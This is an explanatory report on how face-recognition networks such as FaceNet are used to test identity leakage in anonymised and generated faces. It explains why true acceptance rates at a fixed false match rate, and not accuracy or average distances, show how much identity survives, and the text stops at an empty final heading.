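# Face-recognition networks such as FaceNet as a test of privacy leakage, and what true acceptance rates at a fixed threshold show

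## Face embeddings, match thresholds and the faces under test

A face-recognition network, or recogniser, is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Computer-vision researchers use recognisers to test privacy in software that alters a face in a photograph to hide whose it is, and in generative models that produce portraits of people who do not exist. To check whether a real person is still recognisable in the result, they usually run a recogniser on each new face and a photograph of a real person, and count how often it accepts the pair as a match. They report a low count as evidence of privacy.

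The face-recognition network in these tests is often called FaceNet, after a network that Google researchers published in 2015, but the FaceNet scores reported in papers usually do not come from Google's network. The tests measure the true acceptance rate at a fixed threshold. This rate means little unless one knows how the threshold was set.

### Faces as points on a sphere

The list of numbers is the face's embedding. FaceNet's has 128 entries, and the network scales it to a geometric length of 1. Every face therefore becomes a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 128 dimensions. The information lies in how far apart two points are, and no single entry stands for the nose or the chin. Google's researchers stored each entry in one byte, so a face takes up only 128 bytes.

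There are two common ways to measure how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are. One is the squared distance $d^2$: subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. The other is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is just the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Expanding the square shows that they carry the same information:

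$$d^2 = \lVert u - v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Two identical embeddings have a squared distance $d^2$ of 0 and a cosine of 1. Embeddings at right angles have values of 2 and 0, and those on opposite sides of the sphere have values of 4 and −1. Papers use either measure, so comparing their thresholds may require a conversion. On one standard test, Google's researchers declared two faces the same person when $d^2$ was at most 1.242, which is equivalent to a cosine of at least 0.379.

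### How Google trained FaceNet

Google's researchers trained the network on triplets of photographs. Each triplet has an anchor $x^a$, a second picture of the same person $x^p$ (the positive) and a picture of somebody else $x^n$ (the negative). Writing $f(x)$ for the embedding of photograph $x$, the triplet loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L = \sum_i \max\Bigl(0,\ \lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\rVert^2 + \alpha\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

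A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the stranger's picture is farther from the anchor than the same person's picture by at least the margin $\alpha$, measured in squared distance. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the same person's picture is at squared distance 0.9 and the stranger's is at 1.0. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.1, so the triplet still adds 0.1 to the loss and training continues to widen the gap.

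Most randomly drawn triplets satisfy the condition early on and so contribute nothing further to training. The researchers therefore searched each batch of photographs for harder ones. Always choosing the most confusable stranger could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding, so they chose strangers who were farther away than the positive but still inside the margin. They trained the network on 100 to 200 million face photographs of about 8 million people, and Google released neither the photographs nor the network.

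The loss only compares distances with one another, so training does not set the distance below which two faces count as the same person. Someone has to choose that threshold afterwards, from data.

### Pairs, thresholds and two rates

The data for that choice are pairs of photographs. A mated pair shows the same person twice, and a non-mated pair shows two different people. The threshold is the degree of similarity above which the recogniser declares a pair to be one person. In terms of distance it is an upper limit, $t$, on $d^2$. Google's researchers wrote $P_{\text{same}}$ for the set of all mated pairs and $P_{\text{diff}}$ for the set of all non-mated pairs, and defined two rates:

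$$\mathrm{VAL}(t) = \frac{\bigl|\{(i,j)\in P_{\text{same}} : d^2(x_i,x_j)\le t\}\bigr|}{|P_{\text{same}}|}, \qquad \mathrm{FAR}(t) = \frac{\bigl|\{(i,j)\in P_{\text{diff}} : d^2(x_i,x_j)\le t\}\bigr|}{|P_{\text{diff}}|}$$

Google's validation rate (VAL) is the share of mated pairs that the recogniser accepts. It is more commonly called the true acceptance rate (TAR). Privacy papers have inherited this inconsistent terminology. *Disguise without Disruption* (2023), which presents an anonymisation method, uses Google's term but defines it as the true positive rate at a certain false positive rate, which is the same quantity.

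In strict biometric usage, the false acceptance rate (FAR) applies to a whole system, such as a passport gate, and is measured over complete attempts to get through. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that the algorithm accepts. The two rates differ when the camera sometimes fails to capture a usable face, because an impostor whose face is never compared cannot pass. For a gate that allows one try, FAR equals FMR multiplied by the share of attempts in which capture succeeds. If the gate allows several tries, FAR can exceed FMR. Privacy papers compare stored pictures and have no gate, so the rate they report as FAR is nearly always an FMR, and this report uses FMR from here on.

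A looser threshold accepts more mated and non-mated pairs, so it raises both TAR and FMR. Any recogniser reaches a TAR of 1 if the threshold is loose enough. Researchers therefore fix the FMR first, most often at 0.001, find the threshold that produces it on a set of non-mated pairs, and then measure the TAR at that threshold.

*How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of anonymisation methods, sets its thresholds using 3 million non-mated pairs. For a combined score from several recognisers, the cosine threshold is 0.172 at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001 and 0.316 at 0.0001. The individual recognisers' thresholds ranged from 0.165 to 0.355 across the same three rates. A cosine of 0.25 between two faces is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and it is a mistake to apply one recogniser's threshold to another.

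### The LFW pairs

Many of the published figures rest on a single collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) presented its 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, all from news articles on the web. The standard test has 6,000 pairs, half of them mated, in ten subsets with no people in common. For each mated pair, Huang and colleagues picked a person at random from the 1,680 with two or more photographs, then picked two of that person's pictures. For each non-mated pair, they picked two people at random and one picture of each.

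To score a recogniser, one sets the threshold on nine subsets, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each subset has been tested. Accuracy is the average share of pairs, mated and non-mated together, that the recogniser classifies correctly. The same pairs can also be used to calculate a TAR at a fixed FMR, but with 3,000 non-mated pairs, an FMR of 0.001 means only three falsely matched pairs.

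*Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the collection's website, lists seven mislabelled test pairs that are marked as mated but actually show two different people. The collection's makers leave the errors in so that old and new scores stay comparable. A flawless recogniser would therefore reject about 0.2 per cent of the "mated" pairs, which matters when competing networks differ by a few tenths of a per cent.

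### The FaceNet that privacy researchers actually run

Google did not release its FaceNet network, so others usually use an open version that David Sandberg wrote in the programming framework TensorFlow. Sandberg opened the GitHub repository, named "facenet", in February 2016, and more than 14,000 users had starred it by 2025, according to its catalogue record on Ecosyste.ms, *Face recognition using Tensorflow*. A later package, *Face Recognition Using Pytorch*, converts the same weights to PyTorch, another framework, where one line of code downloads them. On a test input, its outputs matched the originals to about one part in a million.

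Sandberg's networks produce embeddings, as Google's do, but differ in architecture, training data and training method. They use the Inception-ResNet-v1 architecture, and Sandberg trained the two best-known ones on public photographs of well-known people. One used VGGFace2, with about 3.3 million images of some 9,000 people, and the other used CASIA-WebFace, with about 450,000 images of 10,575 people. Both were trained as classifiers, without triplets, to identify which person in the training set a photograph showed. After training, the user discards the final layer, which has one output per person, and keeps the 512 numbers just before it as the embedding. Two pictures of the same person outside the training set get similar embeddings as a by-product of learning to tell the training people apart.

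Sandberg (2018), in *Validate on LFW*, gives the network trained on VGGFace2 an accuracy of 0.9965 and a true acceptance rate (TAR) of 0.984 at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001. The network classifies all but 21 of the 6,000 pairs correctly, and at the strict threshold set by that FMR it accepts about 2,951 of the 3,000 pairs that show the same person. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace reaches an accuracy of 0.9905. Google's researchers had reported 0.9963 for the original FaceNet.

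Sandberg's training notes, *Training using the VGGFace2 dataset*, qualify these figures in ways that papers rarely repeat. The 0.9965 comes from the last evaluation. The mean of the last ten was 0.9950, which Sandberg thinks is nearer to what others would get on retraining. The score also depends on preparing the pictures exactly as in training. The network expects brightness values to be rescaled by one fixed rule for all pictures, and if the user rescales each picture separately, the TAR drops from 0.984 to 0.924. In a privacy test, this mistake would make the recogniser look easier to fool than it is. The one safeguard is to report its TAR on unaltered photographs as well.

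VGGFace2 contains some of the people in LFW, and Sandberg did not remove them. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014) forbids training on anyone who appears in a test set. The published figures may therefore slightly overstate the network's accuracy, since some of the people it was tested on were also in its training data. Nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Privacy papers seldom mention Sandberg, but their training data show that the "FaceNet" they use is not Google's. Gafni, Wolf and Taigman (2019), in *Live Face De-Identification in Video*, credit Google for their "FaceNet" but describe two versions, one trained on VGGFace2 and one on CASIA-WebFace, neither of which Google used. On unaltered LFW photographs, their VGGFace2 version had a TAR of 0.986 at an FMR of 0.001. This is within the spread that Sandberg reports, so the weights are very probably his or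 a copy of them. *CIAGAN* (Maximov, Elezi and Leal-Taixé, 2020) and *CFA-Net* (2021) used the same pair of networks. *A Key-Driven Framework for Identity-Preserving Face Anonymization* (2024) describes its "FaceNet" as an Inception-ResNet-v1 trained on VGGFace2.

Recognition research has since moved on, mostly by refining the classifier approach. ArcFace (2018) adds a fixed margin to the angle between a face's embedding and the centre of its own person's cluster, which forces training to pack each person's embeddings tightly together on the sphere. CosFace, from the same year, subtracts the margin from the cosine of that angle instead. AdaFace (2022) varies the margin with picture quality, so that photographs too blurred to identify disrupt training less. Newer recognisers tend to be harder to fool. In *StyleID* (2022), a privacy filter that gave some protection against FaceNet gave very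 little against two of them.

### Anonymised faces and generated faces

An anonymised face is a photograph altered so that the person in it should no longer be identifiable. Many papers say "de-identified" instead. The old methods, blurring and pixelation, often degrade the picture so much that software can no longer detect a face in it.

Gafni and colleagues considered someone who wants to leave a video message in a public forum without revealing who they are. Their software changes the nose, eyes, eyebrows and mouth in each frame but keeps the pose, expression, lip movements, lighting and skin tone. Anyone with a gallery, meaning a set of named face images to compare with the speaker's face, could try to identify the speaker, as an employer could with a staff directory.

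How much of the original face can survive depends on how the software works. Gafni and colleagues give their network the real frame and train it to make the output less recognizable as the same person. Maximov and colleagues cut the face out first. Their network receives the background and forehead, plus a sparse drawing of the facial outline, the mouth and the bridge of the nose, and generates the rest. Less of the original face can leak into the result this way, though the drawing still passes on some of the person's features.

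A generated face comes from a generative model and is meant to show nobody real. The best-known examples are on the website This Person Does Not Exist, which since 2019 has shown a new portrait at each visit. The model behind it learned from 70,000 photographs on the picture-sharing site Flickr. If a scammer uses one of its portraits on a dating profile, someone they are messaging might run the picture through a face search engine. If the portrait is too close to one of the training photographs, the search may return the name of a Flickr user who has no connection to the scam.

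Researchers use the term identity leakage for the survival of a real person's identity in an anonymised or generated face. For an anonymised face, they can test whether the recogniser still matches it to the original. Pairs are much harder to define for generated faces, which have no original and therefore no real photograph that can be labelled as the match.

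## How the test is run on anonymised and on generated faces

To test an anonymiser, researchers can take pairs of photographs of the same person from a collection such as LFW, alter one photograph in each pair, and check whether a recogniser still matches the two. Gafni and colleagues ran this test in 2019. Maximov and colleagues repeated it a year later to compare their own software, CIAGAN, with the earlier anonymiser.

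### The test on anonymised faces

The procedure has five steps.

1. A face detector finds the face in each photograph, and software crops it and brings it into a standard position. Gafni and colleagues locate 68 points on the face and work out the rotation, scaling and shift that best line them up with an average face.
2. The anonymiser alters the second photograph of each pair and leaves the first alone. In Gafni and colleagues' software, a network produces a new face together with a mask, which sets for each pixel how far the new face replaces the real one.
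3. The recogniser turns both photographs into embeddings, and the tester computes the distance between them.
4. The tester finds the threshold that gives an FMR of 0.001.
5. The tester calculates the TAR at that threshold.

The unaltered photograph represents one from the attacker's gallery. It was taken on a different occasion from the altered one, so the pose, lighting and haircut may differ.

Gafni and colleagues' software altered one photograph in each LFW pair, which reduced the true acceptance rate (TAR) of the FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 from 0.986 to 0.038. At the lower rate, the network still accepted about 114 of the 3,000 mated pairs. The TAR of the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace fell from 0.965 to 0.035. How well the alteration protects privacy at a TAR of 0.038 depends on what the attacker does with the matches.

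These figures are for one setting of the software. A single weight controls how strongly training pushes the output away from the real person, as measured by a built-in face recogniser. When Gafni and colleagues increase this weight, the output face differs more from the real one, so a different weight would have given a different true acceptance rate.

The lower-resolution version of the software also had LFW photographs in its training data. Gafni and colleagues say their results come from the higher-resolution version unless they specify otherwise. That version was trained on other photographs, so the LFW figures are probably unaffected by overlap between training and test photographs.

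### Which strangers set the threshold

Gafni and colleagues do not say whether the pairs of different people used to set their threshold contained altered photographs. They describe altering the second image of each pair, but that sentence is about pairs showing the same person.

The true acceptance rate (TAR) can depend on which pairs the tester uses to set the threshold. An altered face may lie farther than an unaltered one from every real face, including those of strangers. In that case, a threshold set on non-mated pairs with one altered photograph will be looser than one set on unaltered pairs, so it will accept more mated pairs and give a higher TAR for the same software.

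After describing LFW's mated and non-mated pairs, Maximov and colleagues say more clearly that they anonymise the second image in every pair. This implies that they set their threshold on non-mated pairs with one anonymised image. They do not say whether they fitted it across subsets or within each one. Within a subset of 300 non-mated pairs, an FMR of at most 0.001 would allow no false matches, so the most similar pair of strangers alone would determine the threshold.

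The results of both papers, as TAR on LFW at an FMR of 0.001, are as follows.

| Second photograph of each pair | FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 | FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.986 ± 0.010 | 0.965 ± 0.016 |
| Altered by the software of Gafni and colleagues | 0.038 ± 0.015 | 0.035 ± 0.011 |
| Altered by CIAGAN, from Maximov and colleagues | 0.034 ± 0.016 | 0.019 ± 0.008 |

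Maximov and colleagues describe the two gains as 10.5 and 45.7 per cent better anonymisation. The first gain is 12 pairs out of 3,000, well within the margins, which presumably give the spread across the ten subsets. The second is 48 pairs and looks more reliable. But the top two rows match the 2019 figures to the last digit, so Maximov and colleagues seem to have copied them without rerunning the software. If Gafni and colleagues set their threshold on unaltered strangers, the two methods were tested differently.

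### Searching a gallery

An attacker might also search for a person among many, as well as accepting or rejecting one pair at a time. Gafni and colleagues simulated such a search. They gave each frame from videos of six celebrities to an ArcFace network, which computed a probability for each of 54,000 people. They then sorted the people by probability and noted the rank of the true one. They chose ArcFace partly because its training data and loss differ from those of the recogniser built into their own software.

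In the original frames, the true person usually ranked first, with a median rank of 1 for all six people. After anonymisation with the higher-resolution software, the six medians averaged 2,776 and ranged from 408 for the actress Sarah Jessica Parker to 8,058 for the singer Selena Gomez. The lower-resolution software hid people somewhat better, with an average median of 3,773.

Gafni and colleagues present these ranks as a success, and a search that returns ten names would miss a person at rank 2,776. But random ranking would put the true person at about rank 27,000. The average median is in the top 5 or 6 per cent of the list, and Parker's is in the top 1 per cent. A recogniser that seldom accepts the altered face as a match can evidently still rule out most of the wrong people. Some of this ability may come from features the software keeps on purpose, such as skin tone, or leaves outside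 the altered region, such as hair, but an attacker can use those too.

Maximov and colleagues ran a search on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. For each photograph, they found the nearest neighbour and counted how often it showed the same person, a measure they call Recall@1. They used a pre-trained FaceNet and a second recogniser they had trained themselves.

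| Treatment of the photograph | Recall@1, FaceNet (%) | Recall@1, own recogniser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Light blur | 57.2 | 16.9 |
| Heavy blur | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation, 8 by 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CIAGAN | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Pixelation gave the best anonymisation, with recognition at the level of random guessing, but neither of the two face detectors could find a pixelated face. Both found more than 97 per cent of CIAGAN's faces. Any of these numbers can mislead when read alone. For example, the same lightly blurred photographs appear barely anonymised when tested with FaceNet and fairly well anonymised when tested with the other recogniser.

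Maximov and colleagues also tested whether people can be identified from the sparse drawing that CIAGAN works from. A recogniser trained only on such drawings identified up to 30.5 per cent of real photographs, so the outline of a face reveals a good deal about identity. When they extracted drawings from CIAGAN's output, the figure fell to 1.9 per cent. They attribute this to the network blending the drawing with features of another identity, which the user chooses.

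If the detector in step 1 misses a face in the original photograph, the software leaves that face unchanged. Maximov and colleagues say that neither their method nor competing methods can be used where anonymity must be guaranteed. A TAR measured on detected faces does not include the missed ones.

### What human observers made of the videos

In one of two small studies with people, Gafni and colleagues tested whether the altered videos looked natural, using eight videos of people who were not famous. Twenty observers, who knew what kind of manipulation to expect, tried to tell altered videos from real ones and were right 53.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This study measured how realistic the videos looked, not whether they protected privacy.

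The other study, by Gafni and colleagues, did test identity. It used five people from a television show who had the same ethnicity and similar hairstyles, so that observers could not rely on cues around the face. Observers easily matched unaltered pictures to an album of the five, but after anonymisation their answers had little relation to the true identity.

A line-up of five lookalikes is difficult, and a friend or colleague has much more information about a person than a stranger with a photo album. Maximov and colleagues contest the finding, writing that people can often identify faces altered by the 2019 software and that they could still recognise the actor Nicolas Cage in one of its published examples. They offer this as an observation and did not run a study.

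### A forerunner with a looser threshold

Wu, Yang and Ling (2018), in *Privacy-Protective-GAN for Face De-identification*, evaluated their anonymiser with a FaceNet from Sandberg's repository. They had trained the anonymiser against another recogniser, Light CNN, and tested it on a different network because it might have learned to exploit Light CNN's particular weaknesses.

Wu and colleagues used MORPH, a collection of 55,000 photographs of more than 13,000 people, and kept only the men. They grouped the men by race (black or white) and into three age bands, and fine-tuned FaceNet separately for each group. They fitted the threshold in ten rounds on test pairs, half mated and half non-mated, much as LFW's makers prescribe. They call the result the optimal threshold and report accuracies above 97 per cent for the black groups and 94 per cent for the white groups. The pairs appear to be unaltered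 photographs, though they do not say so outright.

A threshold chosen for accuracy does not fix the false match rate (FMR). If a recogniser is 97 per cent accurate on a balanced set and its errors fall equally on matching and non-matching pairs, it accepts 3 per cent of pairs of different people, thirty times the rate in the later test. The anonymiser then has to change each face more to avoid a match. Wu and colleagues also made the test harder for the anonymiser by comparing each altered photograph with its own original, which has the same pose and lighting. Gafni and colleagues compared each altered photograph with another picture of the same person.

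Wu and colleagues report the share of altered faces that FaceNet no longer matched, which is 1 minus the TAR. When they trained the anonymiser on all black men or all white men, the share on test photographs was 100 per cent. When they trained it on single age bands, which gave it fewer photographs, the share fell for most bands. It was 93.7 per cent for black men aged 40 and over and 84.7 per cent for white men of that age, so FaceNet still recognised about 15 per cent of the older white men. These figures are not comparable with the 0.038 and 0.034 on LFW because the thresholds, pairs and photographs differ.

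Wu and colleagues also checked whether the software had given anyone another real person's face. They compared each altered face with every original photograph and counted how often it fell within the match threshold of a different person. They found no such case in the two groups they examined, young black men and young white men. Maximov and colleagues made a similar check. They labelled each altered face with the real person whose identity had guided it, and found that recognisers matched faces to these labels no better than chance.

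### The test on generated faces

A face from a generative model has no original to compare it with, so researchers only check whether the recogniser matches it to anyone in the generator's training photographs.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, set out the usual procedure. They compute embeddings for all generated faces and all real photographs, and set a threshold for each recogniser. For each generated face they then find the real photograph with the highest cosine similarity, its nearest neighbour. The result is the share of generated faces whose nearest neighbour lies above the threshold. If $G$ is the set of generated faces, $R$ the set of real photographs, $f$ the embedding and $t$ the threshold, then

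$$\mathrm{Leak}(t) = \frac{\bigl|\{g \in G : \max_{r \in R} f(g)\cdot f(r) > t\}\bigr|}{|G|}$$

If the threshold is 0.30 and a generated face has cosines of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.34 with three training photographs, the face counts as leaked because the highest cosine is above the threshold. With half a million training photographs, each generated face has half a million chances to match a stranger by coincidence.

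Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the threshold using non-mated pairs from LFW, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001, the operational minimum that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends. Because the test needs no mated pairs, it also works with FFHQ, the 70,000 Flickr photographs used to train the generator behind This Person Does Not Exist, where each person appears once. One of their five recognisers is again a reimplementation of FaceNet, this time trained on CASIA-WebFace.

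Many newer generators draw a person from an embedding supplied by a face recogniser, and that embedding reflects how faces vary in the recogniser's own training photographs. The generator of CemiFace, a collection of artificial faces, was trained on the 494,000 photographs of CASIA-WebFace, but the embeddings that steer it come from a recogniser trained on 4.2 million photographs in WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues regard this as a second route by which real identities can get into generated faces. A search of only the generator's own training data would miss identities that entered through the recogniser.

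### StyleGAN2 and five recognisers

Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, were among the first to look for leakage in generated faces. They generated 70,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, then dropped every image, generated or real, that at least one of five recognisers could not process. This left 69,372 generated and 57,094 real images. They did not use nearest neighbours for their main result.

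The researchers formed two sets of pairs. For the first, they matched one half of the real photographs with the other half, which gave 28,547 pairs of different real people. For the second, they paired each of the 57,094 real photographs with one generated face. They reasoned that if nothing had leaked, the distance between a real and a generated face should be about the same as between two real strangers. By this reasoning, shorter distances would mean that the generated faces had reproduced features of people in the training set.

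| Recogniser | Separation of mated and non-mated pairs ($d'$) | Are generated faces closer to real ones than real strangers are? |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMatcher, a commercial product | 13.69 | No detectable difference |
| ArcFace | 9.55 | Yes |
| face_recognition, an open-source package | 5.19 | No, slightly farther |
| SphereFace | 2.11 | Yes |
| FaceNet | 1.60 | No, slightly farther |

The middle column comes from a separate set of photographs that Tinsley and colleagues took of 333 people. It gives the distance between the average scores of same-person and different-person pairs, relative to the spread of the scores, so a higher figure means a better recogniser. Tinsley and colleagues expected the most accurate recognisers to reveal leakage, but the two that did ranked second and fourth. They suggest that the way ArcFace and SphereFace measure angles may play a part, but leave the question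 open.

FaceNet's last place is odd. Its training data and its 512 numbers per face match those of Sandberg's network, which is almost flawless on LFW, yet FaceNet did poorly on frontal portraits taken in good light. A fault in how the pictures were prepared would explain this, and in that case FaceNet's failure to find leakage is weak evidence that there is none.

Tinsley and colleagues also used ArcFace to calculate how the shift would affect matches at a fixed threshold. At the threshold where 0.1 per cent of the real pairs matched, pairs of a real and a generated face matched 6.6 times as often. They conclude that someone in the training set is 6.6 times as likely as someone outside it to be falsely matched to a generated face.

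Their data do not show this. The baseline consists of pairs of training photographs, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent it rests on only about 29 pairs. They did not compare the generated faces with people outside the training set, although they could have used their own 333 subjects. They also ran StyleGAN2 at a setting that reduces variety to improve quality and keeps the faces closer to the average the model has learned. Average-looking faces may be closer to everybody, whether in the training set or not.

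Tinsley and colleagues used nearest neighbours only as an illustration. For two real faces, they showed the three closest generated faces according to each recogniser. MegaMatcher's best candidates scored 9, while the maker's threshold for one false match in a million is 72.

*On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) compared StyleGAN2 faces with FFHQ using an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on CASIA-WebFace, and judged that generated faces could meet the requirement of privacy. It also noted that the test is weak on children. FFHQ contains many children, so StyleGAN2 generates them too, but recognisers have seen few in training and tell them apart badly.

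### Six artificial datasets under a search

Later work examined artificial datasets made for training recognisers. These datasets contain many images of each invented person and are meant to replace photographs gathered from the web without consent. A dataset that reproduces real people defeats that purpose.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six synthetic face datasets: SFace, IDNet, DCFace, GANDiffFace and two versions of IDiff-Face. They describe their method as a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They used a recogniser trained with AdaFace on 12 million photographs to compare every generated image with every photograph in the generator's training set. For DCFace alone, which has about 550,000 images and whose generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, that is about 270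 billion comparisons.

The threshold was set on IJB-C, a standard benchmark of real faces, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.0001, which is ten times stricter than the usual 0.001. Nearly every generated image still had a similarity score above this threshold with at least one training photograph. Taken literally, this would mean that almost all the images in the six datasets are copies of real people.

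Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel sorted the pairs by similarity and had people look at the top 1,500 for each dataset. They excluded pictures of children, pictures that contained no face, and pairs whose faces did not look like the same person. They reported a pair as a leak only if several observers agreed unanimously, and they found such pairs in all six datasets. In DCFace, some were among the top 100, even though its makers had already removed images that were too similar to the training data.

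In this study, the recogniser draws up a shortlist of possible leaks and people decide which are real. This makes the individual leaks more believable than a score alone would, and anyone can check them because Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel published the file names. The study shows that each dataset contains some real people, but it gives no leakage rate, so there could be a dozen or thousands. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel say that human judgement may be biased and does not scale, and they call for a measure that doesn't need it.

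### One real collection for every dataset

In *Beyond Real Faces*, a review later published in npj Artificial Intelligence, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) used one recogniser, an IResNet100, to compare each artificial dataset they could obtain with CASIA-WebFace. They used CASIA-WebFace alone, even when the generator had been trained on a different dataset. They reasoned that the large collections of web photographs overlap, so a person in one is often in another.

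For most generated images, the nearest real photograph had a cosine similarity below 0.4, which they took as a sign of proper separation. They did not derive the 0.4 cutoff from an FMR, and it is higher than any of the thresholds in *How Private is Private?*. Thresholds vary between recognisers, but a nearest neighbour at 0.38 could easily count as a match in a test with a fixed FMR.

They paid more attention to the tails, the small numbers of generated images with very high scores, which were most visible in GANDiffFace, Vec2Face and SFace2. The generator behind GANDiffFace was trained on FFHQ, not CASIA-WebFace, and they attributed its tail to people who appear in both datasets.

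They then looked at the five closest pairs in each dataset and named Vec2Face, IDiff-Face and IDNet as possible cases of leakage. Some pairs were plain mistakes. One CASIA-WebFace photograph of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven different datasets, which suggests a quirk of the recogniser. In DigiFace-1M and MorphFace, the highest scores came from malformed images. DigiFace-1M also had a few outliers with high scores, but its makers rendered it from scans of 511 consenting people, so those faces are unlikely to be copies of CASIA-WebFace photographs.

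### A threshold from real people the generator never saw

*FaceKit* (2026), a medical study, presents a generator for faces of patients with rare genetic syndromes and sets its threshold by comparison with outsiders. A threshold taken from LFW would be of little use because patients with the same syndrome often share facial features, and two of them may resemble each other more than two strangers in LFW's news photos do.

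For the audit, the researchers trained a generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held back 957 photographs of 661 other patients with the same syndromes. They measured how close the held-back photographs came to the training photographs and used those distances to set the threshold. At a setting of 1 per cent, for instance, 1 per cent of the held-back photographs would count as matches. They then generated 4,785 faces, of which 4,746 were clear enough for a detector, and counted how many fell within the threshold distance of a training photograph.

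With all three recognisers and at every setting, the generated faces were no more likely to match a training patient than a new photograph of someone with the same syndrome was. This does not rule out a single copied patient, because an average over thousands of faces could hide one. The result answers the question that Tinsley and colleagues' experiment left open, but for a different model and a much smaller training set.

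### What each test counts

| | Anonymised faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Images compared | An altered photograph and another real photograph of the same person | A generated face and its nearest real photograph |
| What selects the pair | The name labels in the collection | The recogniser |
| Result | Share of mated pairs still accepted | Share of generated faces with a neighbour above the threshold |
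| Point of comparison | TAR on unaltered photographs, such as 0.986 | None, unless the tester holds back real photographs |
| Person at risk | The one in the original picture | Anyone in the training data |

In the anonymisation test, labels establish which images show the same person, and the recogniser is used only to check whether those images still match. An accepted pair therefore does show the same person, apart from the occasional labelling error. In the test on generated faces, the recogniser both selects the pair and determines whether it matches, and there is no label to check the result against. This is why Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel needed observers.

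The two tests also have different denominators. The test on generated faces counts images, so a dataset with 1,000 copies of one real person gets the same score as a dataset with one copy each of 1,000 people.

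## What a true acceptance rate at a fixed false match rate means

Gafni and colleagues' score of 0.038 means that FaceNet still accepted about 4 per cent of the altered photographs as the right person, at a threshold where it accepts about one pair of strangers in a thousand. Four per cent is low, but it is roughly 40 times the rate for strangers.

### Why testers fix the false match rate first

Testers fix the false match rate (FMR) before they measure the true acceptance rate (TAR) because an attacker who gets a match has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an employer compares an anonymised video with the staff photograph of one employee. If the recogniser accepts one stranger in three, a match gives the employer hardly any reason to suspect that employee. If it accepts one in a thousand, the employer may well act on the match.

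Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. At a TAR of 0.038 and an FMR of 0.001, FaceNet accepts about 114 of LFW's 3,000 mated pairs and 3 of its 3,000 non-mated pairs. Although 114 of the 117 pairs it accepts are true matches, it classifies only 52 per cent of all the pairs correctly, barely better than chance. A tester who reported only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the anonymiser had prevented recognition.

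Research on membership inference, the type of attack that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used on artificial datasets, had the same problem. Researchers mostly scored these attacks by accuracy until Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued against it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05 per cent of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but B's guesses are useless, while A fully exposes the few users it targets.

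Carlini and colleagues also tested a real image classifier, trained on 25,000 pictures with another 25,000 held back. They used a simple attack that labels a picture as training data if the classifier's error on it is low. The attack was 60 per cent accurate overall, but only 48 per cent accurate on the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest error, where it should be most reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found no training pictures. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, describes this as the primary measure in recent work. TAR at a fixed FMR is the same measure, with mated pairs in place of training records.

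### What an average distance leaves out

Many papers on anonymisation report the average distance between the embeddings of the original and anonymised faces. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a larger distance indicates effective anonymisation.

The average cosine between anonymised faces and their originals can be misleading. Suppose the recogniser's threshold is a cosine of 0.25. If one anonymiser gives every face a cosine of 0.20 with its original, the recogniser accepts none of them. If a second anonymiser brings nine faces out of ten down to 0.10 but leaves the tenth at 0.90, its average is lower, at 0.18, but the recogniser still identifies one person in ten.

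*How Private is Private?* gives both an average and an acceptance rate for the same photographs in one table. The average is a rescaled dissimilarity between each altered face and its original, so higher means more different. The acceptance rate is the share of faces that the combined recognisers still accepted. One of the methods, TI-DIM, adds a faint pattern to the pixels to mislead recognisers. WeakenDiff and G²Face are two of the methods with middling averages.

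| Method | Average dissimilarity | TAR at FMR 0.01 | TAR at FMR 0.001 | TAR at FMR 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 0.500 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| CIAGAN | 0.450 | 0.161 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| WeakenDiff | 0.222 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| G²Face | 0.210 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.967 |

TI-DIM beats CIAGAN on the average and at the loosest threshold, but it leaves more people recognisable at the two stricter ones, presumably because its scores are more spread out and more faces stay close to their originals. Averages are more misleading in the lower rows. WeakenDiff gives practically no protection, even though its average of 0.222 is almost half of TI-DIM's. It moves faces away from their originals, but rarely far enough to cross the threshold.

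### Chance level

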